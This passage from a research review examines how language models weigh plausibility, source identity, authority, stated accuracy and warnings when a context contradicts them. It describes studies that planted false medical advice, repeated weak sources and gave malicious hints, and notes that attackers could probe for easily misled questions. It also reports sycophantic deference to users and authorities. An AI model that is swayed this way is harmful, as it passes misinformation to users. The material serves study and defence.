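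When the researchers asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. A model's ratings are apparently a poor predictor of which paragraphs change its answers.

### Tests on newer models

The models in these studies are old, and some findings have held up better than others. Plausibility still matters a great deal. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 returned to its own answer about twice as often after an implausible contradiction as after a plausible one. Familiarity also matters a great deal, as four of Jeripity Venkata's five models gave in less often on well-known subjects. Detail had some effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which moved toward a passage that included an explanation even when its task was to ignore the passage.

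The evidence on tone is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that a web page's tone made little difference, but *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that an assertive tone was the most influential feature of false information in a user's medical question. Proprietary models were the most affected by definite, authoritative wording. The two results are compatible if models respond to a firm tone from a user but not in a document. A firm user is harder to contradict, so some of this effect may be accommodation.

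The largest recent test concerns medical falsehoods in different styles of document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They used three kinds of text:

- real hospital discharge notes, with one false recommendation added to each
- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written and checked

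Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study of 20 models, which accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models repeated this as ordinary advice. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, though HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports exceptions.

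Eyal Klang, who helped lead the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and posts doesn't establish this, because the two differ in more than style. The posts contain common myths, which are debunked many times in training text, whereas the researchers made up the recommendations in the notes, so a model is much more likely to recognize the myths. Each note also has a single false line among many true and consistent ones, which make the document coherent and detailed.

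A discharge note also appears to come from a doctor. *ROUNDS* (2026) isolates the effect of the source by changing only who suggests a wrong diagnosis. On one set of skin cases, seven models averaged 34% accuracy when the suggestion came from a clinician and 61% when it came from a layperson. Source vigilance could therefore explain at least part of the advantage of discharge notes, even though the source happened to be wrong.

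### Is plausibility a good guide?

A listener should demand more evidence for a claim the further it is from what they have good reason to believe. A model is therefore right to accept a claimed dose of 45 mg more readily than one of 300 mg, and doing so protects it from misplaced decimal points, jokes and crude vandalism.

Checking plausibility gives models much less protection against anyone who is trying to deceive them. A model that knows the correct dose and accepts any figure within a factor of two of it would reject six of the ten multipliers in *ClashEval* (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 3, 5 and 10) and accept four (0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2). It would look fairly vigilant on the benchmark, but a forger who understood the rule would use only the four it accepts. The errors it accepts are also the ones a person is least likely to catch. A pharmacist would immediately query 300 mg of olanzapine, but might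 not query 45 mg.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a claim that is surprising but true. In the early 1980s most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, so Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium caused many of them seemed implausible. The claim was correct, but a reader who judged it only by its fit with the textbooks would have rejected it.

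Models seem to reject true documents only rarely. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) showed models real documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. Three open models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. These figures resemble the prior bias in *ClashEval*. Models were more likely to keep their wrong answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document. They changed to another wrong answer much more often, about a fifth of the time.

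But most of these truths weren't very surprising. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model's own answer was that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the document gave cholera instead. Someone unsure about malaria could easily believe it was cholera. A better test would compare true claims that a well-informed model has strong reason to doubt with false claims that look equally unlikely. If a model accepted both at the same rate, plausibility alone would explain which claims it accepted.

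Until a model can tell such claims apart, it makes more sense for it to check an implausible claim than to reject it. In the olanzapine question, the model would have had reason to check either 45 mg or 300 mg, because both contradict its own figure of 20 mg. Such conflicts would come up often, since Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that about 25% of unambiguous factual questions bring up conflicting answers in a Google search. The study's annotators had to explain why they chose one answer over the others. They most often cited the number of pages supporting it, but they also considered whether the sources were trustworthy and whether the answer fitted their own knowledge.

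## Which kinds of source models believe

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave language models two equally plausible claims, so the models could choose between them only by considering who made them. They invented both the facts and the sources, so no model could know the right answer or recognize a source from its training.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

The facts concerned 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other things. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality, to an equally believable alternative, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each description was a table with a source, which could be a government agency such as a town's civil registry, a newspaper, a person with an ordinary name, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between the two answers.

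The researchers measured how much the sources changed the model's probability for an answer A:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and the rival answer from a newspaper. Its preference for the government is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favor an answer because of its position.

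All 13 models tested preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Governments ranked first overall and newspapers second, followed by people and social media users. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to either people or social media users. When the models could also choose "Can't be answered", 11 still produced the same ranking. Nine of the 13 gave that option a probability of 20% or less even when neither table had a source and there was nothing to base a choice on.

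Every model also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models favored people with academic titles, older people, women and newspapers from the same place as their subject, but these effects were weak. A local newspaper may well be a better source on when a local building opened, but a person's gender is no evidence of the date.

A model's stated preference between two sources doesn't reliably predict whose claims it will repeat. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, making 195 comparisons across the models. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the one in the model's answers but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two pointed in opposite directions. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favored younger people's claims in their answers but rated older people as more credible.

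Invented facts isolate the effect of the source, but the model has no knowledge of its own to weigh against them. The ranking shows how models choose between otherwise equal claims, and a government agency might still fail to change an answer that a model knows well. Some of the governments' lead may also come from apparent competence, because the researchers matched each agency to its subject, such as a civil registry for a person.

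### When a weaker source repeats itself

The ranking turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users who gave the other answer, and varied how often the users' table appeared:

| Social media side | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
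| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |

Both arrangements that repeated the table made all 13 models prefer the social media answer. Adding a second user made little difference unless the text appeared twice, even though a second source should count for more than a second copy. People make a similar mistake, called the illusory truth effect, when they judge a statement more accurate because they have seen it before.

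Telling the models to assess each source and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, using a frozen copy of itself as a teacher. The teacher read each pair of tables once, while the student read the same pair with one table repeated. Training pushed the student's answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A second part of the training objective, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for the first, kept the student's answers the same when nothing was repeated.

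The training used only newspapers and people as sources. The researchers tested the result on governments and social media users, with a prompt that told the model to consider credibility:

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

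Repetition lost almost four-fifths of its effect, and in the first comparison the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Before training, this model greatly preferred a government agency to no source but barely preferred it to an anonymous user (the 3.4 in the second row), so having any source mattered much more than which source it was. The remedy makes a model more consistent with its earlier preferences, which helps only to the extent that those preferences were sensible.

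### Experts who contradict the model

Models can also defer to someone described as an expert on questions they would otherwise get right. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They followed each question with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B", with no reasons. The person had one of four ranks and endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one.

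On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters got 54% right without help, and Gemma-2-9B got 62%. The endorsements changed their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Who endorses an answer | DeepSeek, right answer | DeepSeek, wrong answer | Gemma, right answer | Gemma, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −8.3 | +2.4 |
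| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +6.7 | −3.8 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | +27.3 | −22.5 |

Both models deferred much more to the physician than to anyone else. The DeepSeek model also became more confident when the physician was wrong. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models and also found that deference on medical questions rose with the speaker's apparent authority.

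A physician's opinion should count for more than a student's, although Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. The models lost accuracy because the experimenters made the physician wrong as often as right, and the models had no way of knowing that. If the effects in the table held, a physician who was right 80% of the time would raise the DeepSeek model's accuracy by about 23 points, and the model would gain from any physician who was right more than about 48% of the time. The models' response to the first-year student is harder to defend. Both did worse when the student endorsed the right answer, as if the student's choice were evidence against it, which would make sense only if students did worse than guessing.

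The algebra results are less informative. The models scored between 18% and 36% without help, not far from guessing, so they had little knowledge to abandon. A professor's wrong answer even raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 11 points, which deference can't explain. The models also couldn't write out any reasoning before answering, because each answer was taken directly from the probabilities of the option letters. The finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible may therefore not hold when those models are allowed to reason.

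Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that users' claimed expertise hardly affected whether models agreed with them. They gave seven models exam questions in 57 subjects, each accompanied by a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Whether users described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced in the subject changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model.

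### Why expertise counts in some experiments

The expert in Mammen and colleagues' prompts is a third person whose opinion the prompt reports, while in Wang and colleagues' main experiment it is the user. Some of the agreement in Wang and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from going along with the user, regardless of what the user knows. A user's claim to be an expert is also weak evidence, since anyone can make it.

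*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions. Average accuracy varied by at most two points depending on whether users claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none. Outside sources made more difference, and accuracy fell by 16 points when the user reported a wrong answer from "an expert in this area". The largest fall, 29 points, came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It gives no evidence for X, though a model might take it as a request to complete the user's thought.

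*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction in its subtitle, which describes deference to a source and agreement with a user as "not interchangeable". The paper uses matched prompts in which either a verified expert source or a user who claims to be an expert gives the same wrong answer.

The difference between users and third parties probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues also put the opinions in the third person, which reduced agreement, but the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B was still similar whether the opinion came from a beginner or an expert. Their other models included OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which date from 2022 and 2023 and may be worse at using descriptions of expertise. At least one model already agreed with the user 95% of the time, so claims of expertise could hardly increase agreement further.

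Models also respond to how a speaker claims to have reached an answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models wrong results for arithmetic problems. All nine adopted a wrong result more often from a software tool than from a user. They also adopted it more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 points. A calculator is better evidence than a hunch, but the models couldn't verify that the user had used one.

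Some of the deference seems to depend more on the source's rank than on its relevant knowledge. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested one model with wrong notes signed by another participant, the organiser of the session, or a professor of the subject. A signature from either authority raised the error rate by about 10 points, or about 25 if the note gave a reason. Their effects differed by less than two points, although only the professor had evident expertise. The model may have assumed that an organiser would have the answers. Assertive wording had at least as large an effect as authority, adding 16 points without a reason and 27 with one.

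*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models deferred more to several authorities than to one, which is reasonable if the authorities are independent. But all five also deferred more, by up to 9.9 points, when the authority's claim came after the question instead of before it.

### How models rate real news outlets

A model may have learned the reputations of real sources in training. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess outlets' accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

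The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were worse at recognizing reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate some right-wing vocabulary with misinformation and then applied the association to legitimate journalism.

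The homepage added little. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 78 with only the web address and 86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 77 without the homepage and 79 with it. The researchers see this as a sign that the models may rely on statistical associations instead of evaluating the content. But judging an outlet by its reputation is a normal part of source vigilance, and a person who knew the outlet might not need to see the homepage either. The danger is that a reputation may be out of date, or that a model may judge an unfamiliar outlet by its name.

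Loru and colleagues also compared models with lay people. Fifty Italian speakers assessed news sites by choosing and ranking criteria, then reading the homepage and up to two articles. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the participants' ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of those the participants considered reliable.

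Both groups considered factual accuracy the most important criterion. The agents also valued openness about who owned and funded a site, as professional fact-checkers do, while the participants paid more attention to tone and writing style. The agents stated these priorities, but the experiments by Schuster and colleagues give reason to doubt that such priorities determine which claims a model accepts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested choices instead of ratings and found that models' preferences for real sources sometimes completely overrode the content. Simple instructions often failed to remove those preferences.

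### Should the speaker's identity count at all?

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) argues against responding to these biases by making models ignore who is speaking. Loi begins with experiments in which the speaker's name affects a model's judgment of an argument.

In an exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt at 0.65 out of 1 when no author was named. The rating fell to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, and to 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation close to that party. The model explained that the argument seemed inconsistent with the party's usual support for public spending. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician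 known for fiscal conservatism. This time the model took the unexpected position as a sign that the case must be strong.

The ratings in each conversation came one after another, so earlier ones could have influenced later ones. A larger study used separate requests and collected 2,976 ratings from six systems. GPT-6 Sol's ratings of two arguments about American AI policy show the effect most clearly:

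| Argument | From CODEPINK, an anti-war group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The model apparently reacted to an anti-war group making a national-security argument, since a general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings. The study had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the rating or naming College Republicans raised it. The size of the effect also varied by system, and the differences were small for GPT-4o on every pair tested.

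Loi objects that the models mixed up three questions: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really made the argument. If CODEPINK probably didn't write a text, that is a reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't make the text's reasoning any worse.

Loi considers two kinds of rules for AI systems. The "Platonic" approach has them judge claims only on logic and evidence, or at most follow fixed rules about when a speaker's identity matters. The "Liberal" approach lets them weigh the source in context if they give their reasons, treat all sides alike and remain open to challenge. Under this second approach, a system's way of forming beliefs is acceptable if people who share the aim of inquiring together could not reasonably reject it.

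Loi accepts that the speaker is irrelevant to a mathematical proof, but most of what models read is testimony they can't check, and the source of testimony is evidence about whether it's true. A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful is more credible than one who denies it, because the admission goes against the executive's interests. This holds only if the executive really said it and really stands to lose by it. Loi doubts that anyone could write rules in advance for every such case, because how much a speaker loses by departing from an expected position varies so much with the circumstances.

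The argument for using source information is convincing and doesn't depend on the Liberal approach. If physicians answer medical questions correctly more often than students, a model that ignores the difference will make more mistakes. The argument against fixed rules is weaker. In the exploratory study, Claude was free to weigh sources in context, and it treated a surprising position as suspicious in one conversation and as persuasive in another. Loi doesn't test whether models can reason reliably about what a speaker stands to lose by making a statement. A fixed rule to answer the three questions separately would prevent much of the confusion, and Loi also recommends separating them.

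A model also needs to consider the relevant facts about a speaker. Training, access to the evidence and a record of accurate answers all make a speaker more likely to be right. A large following may do so on some subjects, but gender doesn't. Loi adds that a model should base its expectations of a source on the source's documented positions and record, not on stereotypes. By this standard, a model is wrong to reject a reliable right-leaning newspaper because its vocabulary resembles that of unreliable sites, even if the resemblance is real.

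## Stated accuracy and warnings about a source

A title such as "professor" only suggests how often a source is right. A prompt can also state the source's accuracy, or tell the model not to trust the source at all. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tried both on small reasoning models and compared the results with Bayes' rule.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

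The researchers took exam questions with four options and added a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions attributed the answer to "my friend" or "a professor". They tested Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B, open models that write out their reasoning before answering.

For each model, they picked 800 questions and one option from each, correct or incorrect. They chose these pairs so that the model's probability of giving the option without a hint ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 100%. To estimate the probabilities, they asked Qwen and Gemma each question 500 times per condition, and SmolLM3 200 times. This much repetition takes a lot of compute, but it detects changes that a single answer would miss, such as a rise from 10% to 40%.

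The dog's opinion had a surprisingly large effect, adding an average of 2.40 to the log-odds of the named option in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. One of Qwen's replies included the line "Maybe the dog knows basic physics." The friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's, and the professor's added 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. In the running example, Qwen's shift for the dog raises X from 10% to 55%, and its shift for the professor raises X from 10% to 84%. By the earlier formula, these shifts correspond to sources that are right 79% and 94% of the time.

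### The exponential tilt

The hints changed the models' answers in a regular way. A hint added a roughly constant amount, Δ, to the log-odds of the named option and left the ratios among the other options about the same. Guo and colleagues call this an exponential tilt, because it multiplies the odds of the named option by e^Δ. If p is a model's probability for an option without the hint, its probabilities with the hint are:

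named option X: p(X) × e^Δ / [1 − p(X) + p(X) × e^Δ]

any other option j: p(j) / [1 − p(X) + p(X) × e^Δ]

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to X and 60%, 20% and 10% to the other three options. A Δ of 2.40 multiplies the odds of X by 11. X rises to 55%, and the others fall to 30%, 10% and 5%, still in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1.

The average shift was about the same for options that started anywhere between 10% and 90%. The ratios between the other options were less constant. In Qwen, for instance, odds of 3 to 1 became about 3.5 to 1.

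Δ also varied a lot between questions, even with the same source. The researchers therefore split it into two parts, one for the source and one for how easily a hint moves the model toward the hinted option on that question. When the dog moved a model a long way on a question, the friend usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Using a question's Δ for two of the sources to predict its Δ for the third cut the prediction error by a factor of about three to four.

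A listener who followed Bayes' rule would also produce a tilt whenever the source's mistakes fell evenly on the wrong options, so a tilt isn't a fault in itself. It may not be general either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models in its arithmetic tests also gave their original preferences only 0.20 to 0.65 of their proper weight. With a weight of 0.4, a 9 to 1 preference for the model's own answer shrinks to 2.4 to 1 before the claim adds anything. That paper measured the probability of each answer directly, whereas Guo and colleagues counted answers after open-ended reasoning, which may explain the difference.

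### Stating how often the source is right

The researchers tested whether the size of the shift matches the source's reliability by replacing the dog with "an independent predictor". They told the model how often the predictor was right, that it picked one of the three wrong options at random when it was wrong, and that it had chosen X on this question. These are the assumptions behind the earlier formula, so the recommended shift is ln(3r/(1 − r)), where r is the stated accuracy. They used 200 question-option pairs for each model.

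| Stated accuracy | Recommended shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule X out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, or 25% and 7% of that amount. A test that used only a 95% accurate source would have made Qwen look almost perfectly calibrated. Gemma moved too far for the weak predictors and not far enough for the strong ones, so gullibility alone doesn't explain its errors.

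Both models moved toward X even when the predictor was no better than chance. When the prompt described it as never right, Qwen chose X 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, compared with 49% for both without a hint. The shift also didn't always shrink as the predictor's stated accuracy fell, since both models moved further for a 1% accurate predictor than for a 5% accurate one.

Part of the shortfall at the top of the scale may come from the measurement. With 200 answers per question, the measured log-odds can't go above about 6, which hides some of the increase for options the model already favored. This limit can't explain why a useless predictor moved the models toward its answer.

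### "The answer is not X"

When a professor said that the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. This shows that both models can move away from a named option and that the method can detect it. Because this hint also names X, a habit of repeating whichever option the prompt mentions can't fully explain the other results, though it may still contribute. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the answer a user states, and very little comes from the opinion expressed around it.

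A model that accepts "not X" from a professor is still following the speaker. To use a predictor that is never right, the model has to combine the prediction with the statement that the predictor is always wrong, and conclude the opposite of the prediction. Three-year-olds had the same difficulty with the puppet that always lied.

### Malicious sources and warnings

Describing the source's intentions reduced the hint's influence more than stating its accuracy did. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was 0.44 in both models, about a fifth of the shift for the dog's hint. The shift should have been negative, since someone trying to mislead would normally name a wrong answer.

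The effect varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. In some of the published examples, the model rejected X because of who had suggested it. In others it treated the suggestion as an order. Gemma, for example, reasoned that it had to select the letter the malicious actor believed in. Where ordinary hints shifted a model's answer strongly, malicious hints tended to shift it too. Among questions where X was wrong, the researchers picked the 20% on which the friend's hint had moved Qwen most, after adjusting for X's initial probability. On these, the malicious hint made the wrong answer 19 percentage points more likely, compared with 6 points for questions picked at random. An attacker could therefore use harmless hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to mislead.

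The researchers also put the professor's and the dog's opinions in a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website. In one version, they warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and told it not to rely on the suggested answer.

| Model and source | Hint alone | Hint in a web excerpt | Excerpt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
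| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

A model that obeyed the warning would have had a shift of about zero. The warning roughly halved the shift in most cases, but the remaining shift was still large. Even Qwen's shift of 0.99 for the dog would raise an option from 10% to 23%. The excerpt made the dog so much more convincing to Gemma that the warning did little more than cancel that increase.

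### Did the models read the hints as instructions?

The models may have taken a hint as a sign of which answer the user wanted, in which case the shift would measure obedience more than belief. Some of the published reasoning supports this explanation. It fits the warning experiment less well, because that prompt included an explicit instruction not to follow the suggestion. The predictor's answer is also a poor guide to what the user wants, since the prompt presents the predictor as an independent source with a known error rate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift toward an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, the models side with the source more often than with the user.

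A more serious objection is that the benchmark assumes the model accepts the stated accuracy. A listener may reasonably doubt it, because people rarely quote a predictor they know is useless. Doubt would raise the shift for weak predictors and lower it for strong ones, which is roughly what happened.

But the doubt would have to be extreme. If Qwen doubted the stated figure and fell back on its own estimate of the predictor's accuracy, then to produce its average shifts at stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, it would have to give the stated figure only a 16% chance of being true and otherwise assume that the predictor is right 95% of the time. Gemma would have to give the stated figure a 10% chance and otherwise assume that the predictor is right 66% of the time. Both models would then be dismissing the prompt's statement about the predictor's accuracy while believing its statement about the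 predictor's answer, with no evident reason to treat the two so differently.

### Can reward training explain it?

Guo and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to follow hints during training. Developers often refine a model by rewarding the replies they prefer and penalising it for moving too far from the original model. If the reward for choosing the hinted answer is R and the strength of the penalty is β, the best strategy adds R/β to that answer's log-odds. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analyse the same kind of reweighting in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

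That result compares a model before and after training, on the same hinted prompt. The experiments compare a trained model's answers with and without a hint. To connect the two, Guo and colleagues divide the final shift into three parts:

final shift = A + B − C

- A is how far the hint moved the original model.
- B is how much training raised the log-odds of the hinted answer when the hint is present.
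- C is how much training raised the log-odds of the same answer when there is no hint.

Suppose that in the original model, X has log-odds of −2 without a hint and −1.5 with one, so A is 0.5. Training raises the log-odds with the hint to +0.5, so B is 2, and the log-odds without it to −1.7, so C is 0.3. The trained model's shift is then 0.5 + 2 − 0.3, or 2.2. C matters because training can change a model's answers to prompts it wasn't trained on.

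The researchers couldn't measure these parts in Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3 because they didn't have those models' intermediate versions, so they built a very small network and taught it 800 artificial questions with four possible answers. The network learned that hints from one source carried no information and that hints from another were right about 47.5% of the time. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either source.

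After this training, the network followed the uninformative source too, but it still followed the better one more. The average shift was again roughly constant over most starting probabilities. Questions that were susceptible to one source tended to be susceptible to the other, and on questions with middling starting probabilities, much of this overlap came from C.

The experiment shows that indiscriminate rewards can make a useless source persuasive, but not that the developers of these language models gave such rewards. The similarity to the language models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose which stage of training to analyse partly for that similarity. They say the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

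Models may also start following hints before instruction training. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models, including base models without that training. Wrong answers endorsed by an expert, a random person or the user also swayed the base models. In the formula, A may already be large at this stage. Models would learn this from ordinary text without any reward, since a sentence saying that an expert chose an answer is probably followed by that answer more often than by another.

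### Stated accuracy in larger models

Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3 have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way. Tests by De Marez and colleagues on models with up to 32 billion parameters give some reason to expect larger models to do better. The larger instruction-trained models favored the truth more strongly and were less sensitive to pressure.

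Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The prompt then reported the answer of a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy that varied from 50% to 100%. Gemma changed its answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but it overreacted to disagreement. Its confidence changed 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule when the other model disagreed, and only 1.1 times as much when the other model agreed. These results come from trials where Gemma's first answer was hidden, and it changed its answer much less often when the first answer was shown.

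The table shows how confident Gemma had to be before it stuck with a hidden first answer at least half the time:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence Gemma needed | Confidence Bayes' rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

The prompt gave 50% as chance accuracy on these questions, so the first row is another case of a model following an uninformative source. Kumaran and colleagues found similar overreactions in GPT-4o.

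Among larger and more recent models, the results differ widely. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning turned off. The prompts attributed a wrong option either to "a subject expert" or to a source with a stated accuracy. The figures show how often a model that had answered correctly without a hint switched to the wrong option:

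| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma-4-31B clearly used the stated accuracy, and Claude distinguished the 90% source from the other two. Qwen3-32B ignored the number, so the fault Guo and colleagues found can also occur in a model more than ten times the size of those they tested. All four models followed an unnamed expert more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, which suggests that the label "expert" still affects them more than an accuracy figure.

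A low rate of switching isn't necessarily good judgment. Many of these questions have ten options, and on those, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 81. A model that accepted the 90% figure should switch to the source's answer unless it was at least 90% sure of its own, assuming it considered the other nine options equally likely. The four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without a hint, so GPT-5.4's 9.6% may show too little trust in a good source. Its 7% for the weaker sources is also hard to interpret, because Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often an irrelevant sentence would have caused the same switch.

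Reliability labels on search results had much less effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible wrong answers in web search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models repeated the planted answer 71.5% of the time when the label gave a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% when it gave 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" made slightly more difference, at 70.3% and 74.9%. Gemma-4-31B, one of the six, repeated the planted answer about two-thirds of the time with either number, although it had responded strongly when a sentence just before the answer stated the source's accuracy. Its use of such information evidently depends on where the information appears and what the task is. The models may also have had no better answer available, since many of the questions concerned recent facts.

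Size alone probably won't fix this. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters evidence about a coin, then showed them more tosses. A belief based on 64 tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they had seen the sequence, and 9 to 151 when they had seen only the totals. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave the belief the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Writing out the calculation might also help a model use a stated accuracy, but reasoning in general isn't enough, since the models that trusted the dog had also reasoned before answering.

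### Do warnings also make models reject the truth?

Guo and colleagues' warning applied to excerpts that were nearly always wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would also make models ignore good information. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tests this. Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced their use of planted answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further searches reduced the use of planted answers only to 70.0%, but it didn't lower accuracy.

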